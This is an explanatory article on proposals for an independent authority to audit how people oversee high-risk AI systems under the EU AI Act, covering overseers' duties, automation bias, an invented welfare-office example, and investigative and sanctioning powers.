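# An independent observer authority for human oversight of AI

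## Human oversight of AI and who checks it

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system in use and intervene when needed to reduce the risk of harm. A radiologist provides this oversight when she checks a program's reading of a scan against the scan itself and corrects the report. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement.

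A law of this kind leaves open how anyone would know whether the people assigned to oversee a system actually do so. One proposed remedy is an independent observer authority, a body outside the organisations that build and run AI systems, with the power to investigate their oversight, verify that it meets the law and punish failures. There are several competing proposals, and much of the dispute is about what oversight consists of and how much the law already requires.

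### Four roles

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law gives them reason to. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a clerk who happens to spot an error is being useful but is not performing oversight. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, however diligent the overseer looks.

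Four parties matter in what follows. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service. The operator is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a government office. (EU law calls this party the "deployer" and uses "operator" to cover both providers and deployers.) The overseer is a person assigned to monitor the system and to correct, override or stop it. The observer is an authority outside the provider and operator that checks whether they and their overseers fulfil their oversight duties. It can also impose a sanction, meaning a binding consequence such as a corrective order, a suspension of use or a fine.

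The observer would examine the people who oversee an AI system and the conditions in which they work, including their training, the time they have and their employer's instructions. It would not review the system's individual outputs. A hospital's compliance officer comes fairly close to this role, and Gaube and colleagues count the officer's work as a layer of oversight in its own right, but the officer works for the hospital. The national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules including the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, are external to the organisations they check. Whether they already amount to an observer is disputed.

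One person or organisation may hold several of these roles. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and operator. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic program in her work also becomes its overseer when she overrides a reading or reports a pattern of errors.

### What an overseer does

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the effects. Their worked example is a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices that the program has missed a bleed, judges that the miss endangers the patient, decides to override the program and rewrites the report. The same loop runs more slowly elsewhere in the hospital, where a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, and the clinical lead may suspend the program for some conditions and inform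 the vendor. The slower loop catches faults that no single case would reveal, such as a gradual loss of accuracy.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. First, she has causal power, meaning that her action changes the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing does not give her this power, and a person who can only watch, with no means of interfering, is not overseeing anything in their sense. Second, she has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the risk and about which action would avert it. Third, she has self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this while supervising a fleet of self-driving cars on which almost nothing happens. Fourth, she has fitting intentions, meaning that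 she wants to reduce the risk.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check from outside than others. An inspector can test a stop button but has more difficulty establishing whether a reviewer paid attention on a given day or cared about the outcome.

### Approving every decision, or watching a system run

Overseers work in two arrangements, usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace these metaphors with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. In the first arrangement, the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. In the second, the system's output takes effect unless the person prevents, changes or overrides it.

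A single machine can combine the two. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate), picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch), and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. A human can influence the braking only by adjusting settings beforehand, such as how sensitive the trigger is.

Each arrangement makes overseers hard to check in a different way. A gate leaves a record of every decision, but the record shows only that somebody signed. Baum and Laux note that a sign-off the process requires remains a gate, however routine it becomes. At a switch, an attentive overseer who sees nothing wrong does nothing, so her logs may look exactly like those of a colleague who was asleep. Baum and Laux insist that much of effective oversight consists of this watchful inaction, although it makes no causal difference to the output.

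Baum and Laux also argue that the AI Act's notion of human oversight corresponds to the switch. They read the Act as calling for a person outside the decision process who is ready and able to correct it. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and is widely read as calling for a gate. A reviewer who approves each output can fill both roles, which Baum and Laux treat as a problem for the system's design to solve. Their account agrees closely with the four conditions and the definition by Gaube and colleagues, but Kevin Baum co-authored all three works, so they are not independent sources.

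### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and the operator responsible for organising the oversight.

Article 14 binds the provider. A high-risk system must come with suitable interface tools and a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do, with the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, condenses the list to five abilities:

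1. understand what the system can and cannot do;
2. stay alert to automation bias, the pull towards trusting the machine;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. disregard or override the output;
5. stop the system.

The provider may leave some safeguards to the operator instead of building them all into the product. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a questionnaire for makers and users of hiring software. Several of its questions cover whether the measures left to the operator are feasible, whether the provider has supplied instructions for them, and what information the overseer receives in each case.

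Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), this is the operator's only explicit oversight duty, and it is limited compared with the provider's design requirements. The operator must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions, a duty that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) interprets broadly enough to cover limits set on a system before it runs. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 26 as also requiring the operator to monitor the system, report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities, keep the system's logs for a set period and cooperate with national authorities. Those logs would provide evidence for an audit, which is a systematic examination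 of evidence against a stated standard, ending in a finding.

The main weakness is the standard itself. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which is a result, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The operator's duty is mostly to provide the right people, with training and authority. An operator could do all of this and still have reviewers who miss nearly every error.

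The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but the Commission may now limit Article 14 for certain products where product law protects people at least as well.

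A second postponement is possible because most of the standards are not finished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as in development. But the new dates do not depend on the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note of 20 November 2026, confirms both dates and advises companies against planning for another extension.

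### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older psychological description, in which the output becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People who already have an answer stop looking for evidence against it. Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, and that some employers set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. People also make the opposite error, distrusting a system and overriding outputs that were right. Research on how often overseers fail in practice is mixed, and the question is contested. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* observes that the bias arises at the operator, which chooses the overseers and puts them to work. Article 14 nevertheless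 makes the provider, which may never meet the overseers, responsible for enabling them to resist the bias.

### A welfare office

An invented example illustrates these duties. A welfare office uses an AI system to screen benefit claims. Each month the system flags 10,000 claims as suspect, 1,000 of them wrongly. Five reviewers check the flags, and no payment stops until one of them has confirmed the suspicion. Each reviewer has 120 hours a month to check 2,000 flags, of which 200 on average are wrong. That leaves 3.6 minutes per flag to open the file, work out why the system flagged the claim, look at the evidence, decide and record the decision.

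The software company is the provider here, the office is the operator and the five reviewers are the overseers. The law would very probably apply to them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain systems that govern access to essential public services among the high-risk uses, and it gives an application for a public benefit as a case where people may find it hard to tell whether an AI system has treated them unfairly. The office could not count on avoiding the high-risk class by arguing that a person takes the final decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance, at least for employment, takes into account the system's actual influence on the decision, and that a human's formal last word does not necessarily change the classification. Under the Omnibus, if the system is already in service when the rules start in December 2027 and nobody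 significantly changes its design, the office, as a public authority, has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The office reports that "every flag is reviewed by a person". This may be true in the sense that a reviewer has opened and closed every file. But the conditions are ideal for automation bias, because a reviewer who confirms every flag without reading it will be right nine times out of ten and may hear of her mistakes only if a claimant appeals. The public would want to know the detection rate, which is the share of the system's errors that overseers notice and correct. The office's statement could be true whether that rate was 80 per cent or 8.

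The override rate, the share of all outputs that overseers change or reject, is much easier to measure because the office can take it straight from its files, but it shows little about whether the overseers' decisions were right. If the reviewers rejected 1,000 flags last month, the total would match the number of errors, but they might still have rejected the wrong thousand. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that outsiders can see procedure, such as whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that procedure is "a poor proxy" for oversight that works. The reviewers do not know which of their confirmations were mistakes, their managers see closed files, and a claimant sees one letter, so none of them can tell whether the review is real.

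## The case for an independent observer

The case for an observer is that someone should be able to find out whether a review like the welfare office's works, and that the office shouldn't be the one to do it.

"Observer" is a descriptive label for this role, not an established legal term. The obvious alternative, "guarantor", already has other meanings. Italians call their data protection authority the *Garante*, and Garante Privacy (2024) argued that AI affects fundamental rights so deeply that only strictly independent authorities should supervise it. A coalition's proposal, Hermes Center's *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), calls for an independent national authority for AI in Italy. Both concern the supervision of AI in general, without singling out the people who oversee it. In Spanish criminal law, "guarantor" may refer to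 the human supervisor herself, whose position as guarantor helps determine her criminal liability when automation bias leads to harm (Trincado Castán, *El sesgo de automatización en la supervisión humana*).

### The argument in steps

Put formally, the argument has five premises:

1. Overseers may lack the competence to catch a system's errors, or may have reasons not to try.
2. The operator saves money when review is quick, and the operator also reports on the review.
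3. The people whom the decisions affect cannot see the review.
4. An outside body with access to the evidence could find out whether the overseers do their job.
5. Publishing the findings would often not be enough to make the operator change anything.

If all five premises hold, an outside body should examine oversight and have the power to act on what it finds. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because distrust of insiders is no evidence that an outsider would do better. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) anticipates methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments in the setting where the overseers work. An observer with only a checklist would learn little more than the office's managers already know.

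The first premise is the safest, partly because it claims only that overseers *may* fail. In a randomised study cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show how often the clinicians went wrong. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites experiments in which people preferred a human forecast to an algorithm's even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. He argues that no general assessment of overseers' reliability is available, and that researchers have to test each use of AI locally. This uncertainty arguably helps the case for an observer, because if no general result can settle whether the five reviewers in the welfare office are up to their task, someone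 has to assess them directly.

Competence can also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by an AI system and writes none herself. She may lose the ability to notice when someone has deliberately left out a clause, which comes only from drafting. The lawyer is an illustration, not a measured case, but if skills do fade this way, a training certificate from the first year is weak evidence of competence in the third, and a single check before launch would miss the decline.

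### Who gains from cheap review

The second premise is about money, and some invented figures for the welfare office illustrate it. Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes per flag instead of 3.6. The 10,000 flags then need 2,000 hours a month, or 17 reviewers instead of five. At 4,000 euros each, the 12 extra reviewers cost 48,000 euros a month. Suppose also that the extra time raises the detection rate from 30 to 80 per cent, so that 500 more people a month keep a benefit they are entitled to.

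The office recovers very little of this. If one in twenty of those 500 people would have appealed, and each appeal costs the office 400 euros, careful review saves it 10,000 euros. That still leaves the office 38,000 euros a month worse off. If a wrongly stopped benefit costs a household 600 euros, the claimants together gain 300,000 euros. A manager who looks only at the office's budget would keep the five reviewers, even though careful review is worth several times its cost. The wrongly stopped payments also stay in public funds, which makes the manager's choice even easier.

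Reviewers have their own incentives. Laux mentions lack of time, tiredness and boredom, besides financial self-interest. Laux also cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop, so the operator benefits from having a reviewer whether or not she catches anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, similarly warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and that organisations should not use her to deflect accountability for what the system decides (EDPS, 2025).

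This premise holds more for some operators than for others. A bank that refuses good borrowers loses their interest payments, and a hospital that misses a bleed may face a malpractice suit. Such operators pay for at least part of their overseers' mistakes. The incentive to skimp on oversight is strongest where the mistakes harm people who seldom complain, as in the welfare office.

An operator accused of marking its own work could hire an outside auditor, but an auditor that the operator chooses and pays has a reason to please it. The opinion post *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when the firms being assessed paid for the ratings and supplied much of the information behind them. The analogy is only suggestive, because rating agencies judged financial products rather than the work of reviewers, but it does show that an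 outside auditor is not necessarily independent of the operator.

### What the people affected can see

A claimant who receives a letter stopping her benefit cannot tell from it whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or ten seconds on her file. She may not even know that a machine was involved. EDPS notes that people are not always aware they are subject to automated decisions.

The Dutch government's welfare fraud detection system, SyRI, is a well-known example of how long it can take to discover harm. According to *Algorithms under scrunity*, a post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, SyRI disproportionately targeted low-income neighbourhoods and migrant communities for years before a court ruled that it violated human rights. The post claims that an independent monitoring body could have found the pattern earlier, which is plausible but untested, and the court ended the system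 without one. The case is also better evidence that automated decisions are hard to see into than that their human reviewers failed, because it concerns how the system chose its targets.

A single claimant who goes to court would have difficulty proving her case, and the law helps her only in part. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* recounts that in February 2025 the European Commission dropped its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the problem of evidence in civil suits, from its work programme. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, brings disclosure duties and presumptions in the injured person's favour. But it concerns defective products, not a sound product used in an office with too few reviewers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, contracts will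 settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. The claimant, however, is not a party to the contract between the office and its software supplier.

### Institutionalised distrust

The fullest theoretical basis for an observer comes from Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, who later worked out the gate-and-switch test with Kevin Baum. His 2023 article draws on democratic theory, in which the sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people in a democracy can trust their institutions precisely because distrust is part of the design. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all assume that people in office may fail or cheat, so they protect anyone who takes the risk of trusting those people. Sztompka called this the "paradox of democracy". John Braithwaite's example is the jury, which has twelve citizens instead of one in case some are corruptible.

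Laux applies the idea to the oversight of AI, arguing that the public should trust an AI system under human oversight only if the arrangements around the overseer take into account that she may be incompetent or badly motivated. He distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is final from "second-degree" overseers, who review and correct decisions afterwards. His distrust extends to second-degree overseers, a group that includes auditors and would include an observer. An auditor may know too little about the system, or may go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again.

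Laux derives six principles for human oversight from Sztompka's twelve principles of democratic rule. One of them, justification, comes from the rule that anyone who exercises public authority must justify it with reasons, including proof of competence. Laux takes up a suggestion by the scholar Ben Green that public bodies should justify in writing each algorithmic system they adopt and support their form of human oversight with experimental evidence. An observer could demand this evidence from the welfare office and check it. The observer would also have to prove its own competence, which need not be the same as the overseers'. Laux thinks an auditor of a hospital's AI may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. He also cautions that people agree that deaths and injuries are bad but have no comparable agreement on what a fair outcome is, so a written justification that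 involves values such as fairness can create an illusion of certainty.

Periodical mandates are the counterpart of elections. Laux wants auditors to rotate so that none becomes dependent on the developer it audits. A public observer would not rely on commissions for income, but the same reasoning would favour fixed terms for its leaders and regular changes of the inspectors assigned to an operator. Rotation can reduce expertise, because auditors acquire their skill by vetting systems. Laux therefore suggests some rotation together with a minimum standard of competence.

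Braithwaite's jury is the model for collective decisions, and the AI Act already has a small version of it. The final *Article 14* bars an operator from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Laux, writing about the draft, thought two people were almost always too few for their errors to cancel out. He also warned that larger groups can polarise or amplify a mistake. An observer that followed his advice would have a panel decide serious findings instead of a single inspector, and would set the panel's voting rule in advance.

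Laux's next principle is the limited competence of institutions, where "competence" means legal powers. Institutions tend to extend their remit, and Laux sees a risk that the authorities and certifying bodies under the AI Act will do so, helped by technical expertise that others defer to. His remedy is to have several review bodies of comparable skill check one another. He also considers a market in which oversight providers compete, as Airbus and Boeing did when they developed rival answers to whether a pilot can overrule the automation. An observer would have to accept a narrow remit, and preferably another body able to contradict it.

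The principle of justiciability and accountability means that people can take institutions to court or to an appeal body. Laux adds that lawmakers could consider making overseers liable when they fail intentionally or negligently, as doctors already are. An observer would have to hear complaints from people such as the claimants and allow appeals against its own decisions.

Transparency, the last of the six, applies to the oversight itself. The public should know whether human involvement is real or only apparent, whether the overseers rely on AI in their checking, and how well they did in tests. Laux insists that lay people be able to understand this information, so an observer that put its findings in a 200-page technical annex would fall short. For the welfare office, publishing the detection rate in a single sentence would inform the public better.

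All six principles are relevant to an observer, but Laux does not propose a single body with the power to punish. He directs the principles mainly at public institutions and divides the task of checking overseers among courts, appeal bodies, liability rules, rotating auditors and technical standards, which he thinks should make disclosure of overseers' performance mandatory. His principle of limited powers even weighs against an authority that investigates, judges and fines on its own. He expects the principles to improve the incentives of overseers and auditors, but he is less certain about their effect on competence, which rotation might reduce. Laux gives good reasons to distrust everyone who oversees AI, including auditors, but giving an observer the power to punish needs a separate argument.

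### Why inspection alone may not be enough

Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information but do not ensure accountability, since someone else has to understand, use and apply that information. An audit of the welfare office might establish that the detection rate is 30 per cent, but that finding alone would not restore anyone's benefit or get any reviewers hired. It would change the manager's calculation only if the embarrassment cost the office more than 38,000 euros a month.

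Diakopoulos adds that a finding is harder to evade when its method is sound, because the audited organisation has less room to dispute it. However, even a sound audit does not oblige anyone to act.

AI observatories have run into this limit. HIIG describes them as independent institutions that track where AI systems operate, assess how they affect different groups and publish the results. Brazil launched one as part of its AI plan for 2024 to 2028. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory follows policies and national strategies in 69 countries, which is far from observing reviewers at work. Without legal authority, observatories rely on what HIIG calls "soft power", such as naming and shaming, which has limited impact when institutions ignore their findings. HIIG asks lawmakers to require developers and deployers to give observatories the necessary data and documentation, which implies that observatories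 cannot already demand them.

So the power to compel matters both when the inspector asks for records and when she wants something to change. Without it, the observer would see only the files the office chose to hand over, and would probably also read that a person reviews every flag. With it, the observer could order the office to hire reviewers, or to stop using the system until it had enough of them. Whether fines and orders improve oversight in practice is a separate, empirical question.

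HIIG nevertheless argues that observatories gain agility and independence from having no authority, whereas regulators with enforcement powers are often short of resources, politically constrained and slow to act before harm occurs. It recommends formal channels through which an observatory's research reaches regulators, who can then act on it. This is a serious alternative to giving both jobs to one institution. The five premises require a reliable link between finding a failure and correcting it, but they don't require the same institution to do both. The best reason for combining them is that a finding passed from one body to another can get lost, especially if the second body has other priorities. Laux's worry about concentrated power is a reason to keep them separate.

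Meta's Oversight Board offers some experience with binding decisions made outside the state. Meta created the Board to review its decisions to remove or keep posts. Automated systems make or prepare many of these decisions. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are members of the Board and so hardly neutral, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that such a body needs decisions that bind the company, funding that the company cannot withdraw and control over its own membership. They also want it to publish its reasoning and apply outside standards, as the Board does with international human rights law. But Meta consented to the Board's authority, and a welfare office with something to hide would have little reason to consent to an observer's. The Board also rules on individual posts, whereas an observer would examine whether the moderators had the time and training to judge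 them.

### The public calls of 2026

Calls for independent scrutiny of AI became common in the second half of 2026, but most concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the companies that build them. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports two competing designs from the summer. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. The new body would test models before release, at first on a voluntary basis. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

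In the autumn, demands came from outside the industry. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), published in September, argues that such far-reaching decisions "cannot be left to the companies building the systems", and calls for internationally verified standards. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) criticises the placement of the American government's testing centre inside the Commerce Department, where it has remained through two name changes. *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture* (Karoum, 2026), published in December, proposes a seven-step plan for governing frontier AI.

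*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American plan, comes closest to the observer in structure. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, much as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the developers' organisations, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences. The reasoning is almost the same as the case for an observer: companies now judge their own safety and outsiders usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so someone independent should look earlier and be able to enforce the rules.

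But the examiners would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would have no reason to visit a welfare office, whose software may be far too simple to count as frontier AI. A model that passed their examination could also still be used by an operator that gives its reviewers 3.6 minutes per file. The calls therefore support the general idea that AI companies should not be the only judges of their own safety, but they provide very little support for inspecting overseers.

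Two of the autumn texts cover more than AI models. IPS Journal criticises the UN Security Council for leaving existing social and economic harms, including algorithmic discrimination, out of its September discussion of AI. *The AI Governance Momentum* (Owono, 2026) opens a series on what a "meaningful, multistakeholder, and globally relevant" accountability mechanism for AI should look like. That description is broad enough to include organisations that use AI as well as those that build it.

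## Powers, structure and the course of an audit

Any mechanism that holds the users of AI to account would need a statute. The public calls for such a mechanism leave most of the statute's content open, including what an inspector may demand from a welfare office, what the office may refuse, and who decides on a penalty. Two academic designs and a recent change in EU law supply much of the missing detail.

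*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) sketches several kinds of institution that AI governance might need. One, the "investigator", which checks whether governments, companies and other organisations comply with applicable standards or laws, closely resembles the observer. Stix thinks such a body is warranted mainly where binding rules exist. Her models include the European Ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints about the EU administration, and the inspectors general who audit American federal agencies.

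According to Stix, much depends on whether an investigator has a legal right to internal documents or relies on the goodwill of the organisation it investigates. The breadth of its remit also matters, because an investigator with a broad remit may have to justify particular steps, while a narrow remit makes it clearer what the investigator may look into. An observer of human oversight would have a narrow remit, so its inspectors could ask for the reviewers' rosters without much explanation but could not demand records of the office's lease negotiations.

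The second design comes from Gaube and colleagues. Besides the radiologist's corrections and the slower search for patterns across scans, their framework has a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual obligations. In the radiology example, this layer consists of compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies, who can order retraining, restrict the use of a system, impose sanctions or withdraw certification. They act on a schedule and after events such as a serious incident or a run of patient claims. They judge systems against formal requirements, whatever the local clinicians prefer.

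The compliance layer includes both insiders, such as a hospital's compliance officer, and outside regulators. In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues want a clear separation between compliance and operational staff, but this can exist within one organisation. An observer would be the external part of the layer, and a statute would have to reserve the stronger powers for it.

### The power to know

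An observer needs to know where overseers work and under what conditions to choose its audits sensibly. A public register could list each high-risk system in use, its operator, the number of overseers and the hours they have. Readers of the welfare office's entry could immediately question whether 600 hours is enough to review 10,000 flags, since that leaves 3.6 minutes for each.

Logs add detail, provided they still exist when the observer asks for them. The Digital Omnibus has given the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, the power to make an organisation retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance (*Article 75a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A similar power would help the observer ensure that logs are kept.

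Incident reports would need to cover more than system failures. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a governance guide from Australia's national science agency, describes an outside review board that analyses near misses as well as failures. At the welfare office, a near miss might be an unjustified stop that a reviewer reversed only because the claimant happened to phone that afternoon. The observer would want to know that the reviewer had first confirmed the stop, since the system's error itself is ordinary.

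Complaints are the remaining source. The AI Office may act on a complaint or on its own initiative, and an observer would need to be able to do both. If it waited for complaints, it would rarely visit the operators whose decisions people can't see or don't contest.

The operator could claim confidentiality in return. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, and an observer's statute could contain the same limit. The overseers also have a claim to confidentiality, because a log of how long each file stayed open shows how fast each employee works. The operator could submit such logs without names, and the observer could ask for identities only after opening an investigation.

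### The power to investigate

Product law already contains many of the investigative powers the authority would need. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) provides for market surveillance authorities that can inspect without warning, enter business premises and open investigations on their own initiative. The law firm CMS explains that operators under the AI Act, a broad term in EU law, take on the obligations of "economic operators" under this regulation. The regulation would therefore cover the welfare office.

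Before the Omnibus, the Commission had no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections, except where it took over the role of a market surveillance authority, according to JD Supra's legal note *The EU AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in the negotiators' draft of the Omnibus to those in competition law. The final text allows AI Office inspectors to enter premises, examine and copy records, seal rooms, question staff and record the answers. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

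An observer would depend heavily on the interviews. A log can show that a reviewer closed a file after 40 seconds, but an inspector has to ask her whether the case was obvious or she was behind on her quota. Article 75a allows inspectors to question the people under inspection, "or their representatives, or staff". A statute for an observer should make clear that the inspector chooses whom to question, so that the office's lawyer can't answer for the reviewers. It should also keep managers out of the room and forbid the office to punish a reviewer for what she said there.

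The AI Office can make two kinds of written request under the same article. An organisation may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. It must answer a request made by formal decision, but can ask a court to review that decision. In both cases the AI Office must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline.

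Access to the system is broad but focuses on the product. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the rule that providers must give the authorities full access to their documentation and to the data they used for training, validating and testing a high-risk system. Access to source code has stricter conditions. According to the text published by another firm, Mishcon de Reya, the code must be necessary for assessing the system, and tests and checks based on the provider's documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An observer would seldom need the code, and would usually learn more from an hour beside a reviewer, watching what appears on her screen. The most valuable documents, such as rosters, daily targets and training records, belong to the operator rather than the provider.

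An operator's right to notice conflicts with surprise inspections, because an operator that hears on Monday about a visit on Thursday can double the staff on the review desk. Article 75a addresses this by letting the AI Office use its powers before it opens a formal investigation, which is when it must notify the operator. On arrival, the inspectors must explain the purpose of the visit, the possible fines and the right to go to court.

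Some countries also require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may check that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Legislators who worry about a powerful observer could strengthen this fairly thin safeguard by letting the judge see the file.

### The power to verify

Records can be complete and still misleading, so the observer must be able to gather its own evidence. EU law has a limited version of this power. Under *Article 77*, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system, and the authority must involve them closely. This testing covers only the system, so the observer would also have to test the reviewers, for example by slipping files with known errors into their normal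 work or by re-examining a sample of files they have closed.

Both methods require expertise that a new authority may not have. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, and an observer could hire a former benefits reviewer in the same way. Stix argues for technical capacity inside the institution as well, because an authority without it has to rely on others, possibly the companies themselves, to learn what is technically feasible.

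According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office can now accept binding commitments from providers. An observer could accept them from operators too, since the welfare office probably knows better than any inspector how to rearrange its own work. Each commitment should set a date for the observer to return and check whether the operator has improved its review as promised.

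The organisation under test could fairly ask to know the standard and the method beforehand, but not the date or the planted cases. It should receive the results and have a chance to dispute individual files. Each reviewer's own score is more sensitive. If the organisation learned who missed the most errors, it could dismiss her, report the problem solved and leave everyone else with 3.6 minutes per flag. A statute could limit the organisation to the combined result and let each reviewer see her own score.

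### The power to sanction

An observer's sanctions could run from mild to severe, and it could combine them:

- a warning, which puts the breach on record and sets a date for ending it;
- a corrective order, which requires a particular change, such as more time per flag;
- a fine, either once or as a periodic payment that continues until the organisation complies;
- a suspension, which stops the use of the system until the oversight works;
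- publication of the finding, alone or with any of the others.

The AI Office already has several of these powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand corrective measures from them and fine them.

The right sanction depends on what happens when the system stops. If an observer suspended the screening system at the welfare office, claimants would keep their benefits and the state would bear the cost of any missed fraud. If it suspended the program that checks head scans for bleeding, patients would lose a second check that may catch what a tired radiologist overlooks, so an order to add staff might be safer. Withdrawing certification, which Gaube and colleagues include among the regulator's options, would be a poor response to one operator's understaffing because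 it would penalize the provider and every other customer, including those with excellent reviewers.

A statute must also specify who can be sanctioned. In the air traffic control example, compliance staff can suspend individuals as well as systems. Suspending a controller who ignores alarms makes sense. But punishing a reviewer who has 3.6 minutes for a task that takes 12 would let the office treat its staffing decision as her personal failure. Sanctions should normally fall on the operator, and on individual overseers only if they had the means to do the work and deliberately or negligently didn't.

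The overseen party needs the strongest rights at this stage. JD Supra notes that providers have a right to be heard before a measure is taken, except in an emergency. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification* adds access to the AI Office's file, subject to the protection of business secrets. For general-purpose models, Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that would give a company at least 14 days to comment in writing on preliminary findings. The draft also provides for urgent measures based on an apparent infringement.

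An observer could adopt the same sequence, with written reasons at the end and an appeal to a court. Publishing a finding needs extra care because a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original, whereas a court can refund a fine. The observer could wait to publish until the time for appeal has passed, or publish the operator's reply alongside the finding.

### Whether investigators should also punish

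Stix asks whether an investigator or another institution, such as the European Court of Justice, should hold the power to reprimand. She leaves the question open and doesn't examine separate enforcers.

One reason to separate inspection from enforcement is candour. A reviewer may admit that she stopped reading the files in February if the inspector can't fine her employer or end her career. Under international rules, air accident investigations likewise aim to prevent further accidents and leave blame to others. Another reason is fairness, because inspectors who have spent five months building a case are badly placed to judge how strong it is.

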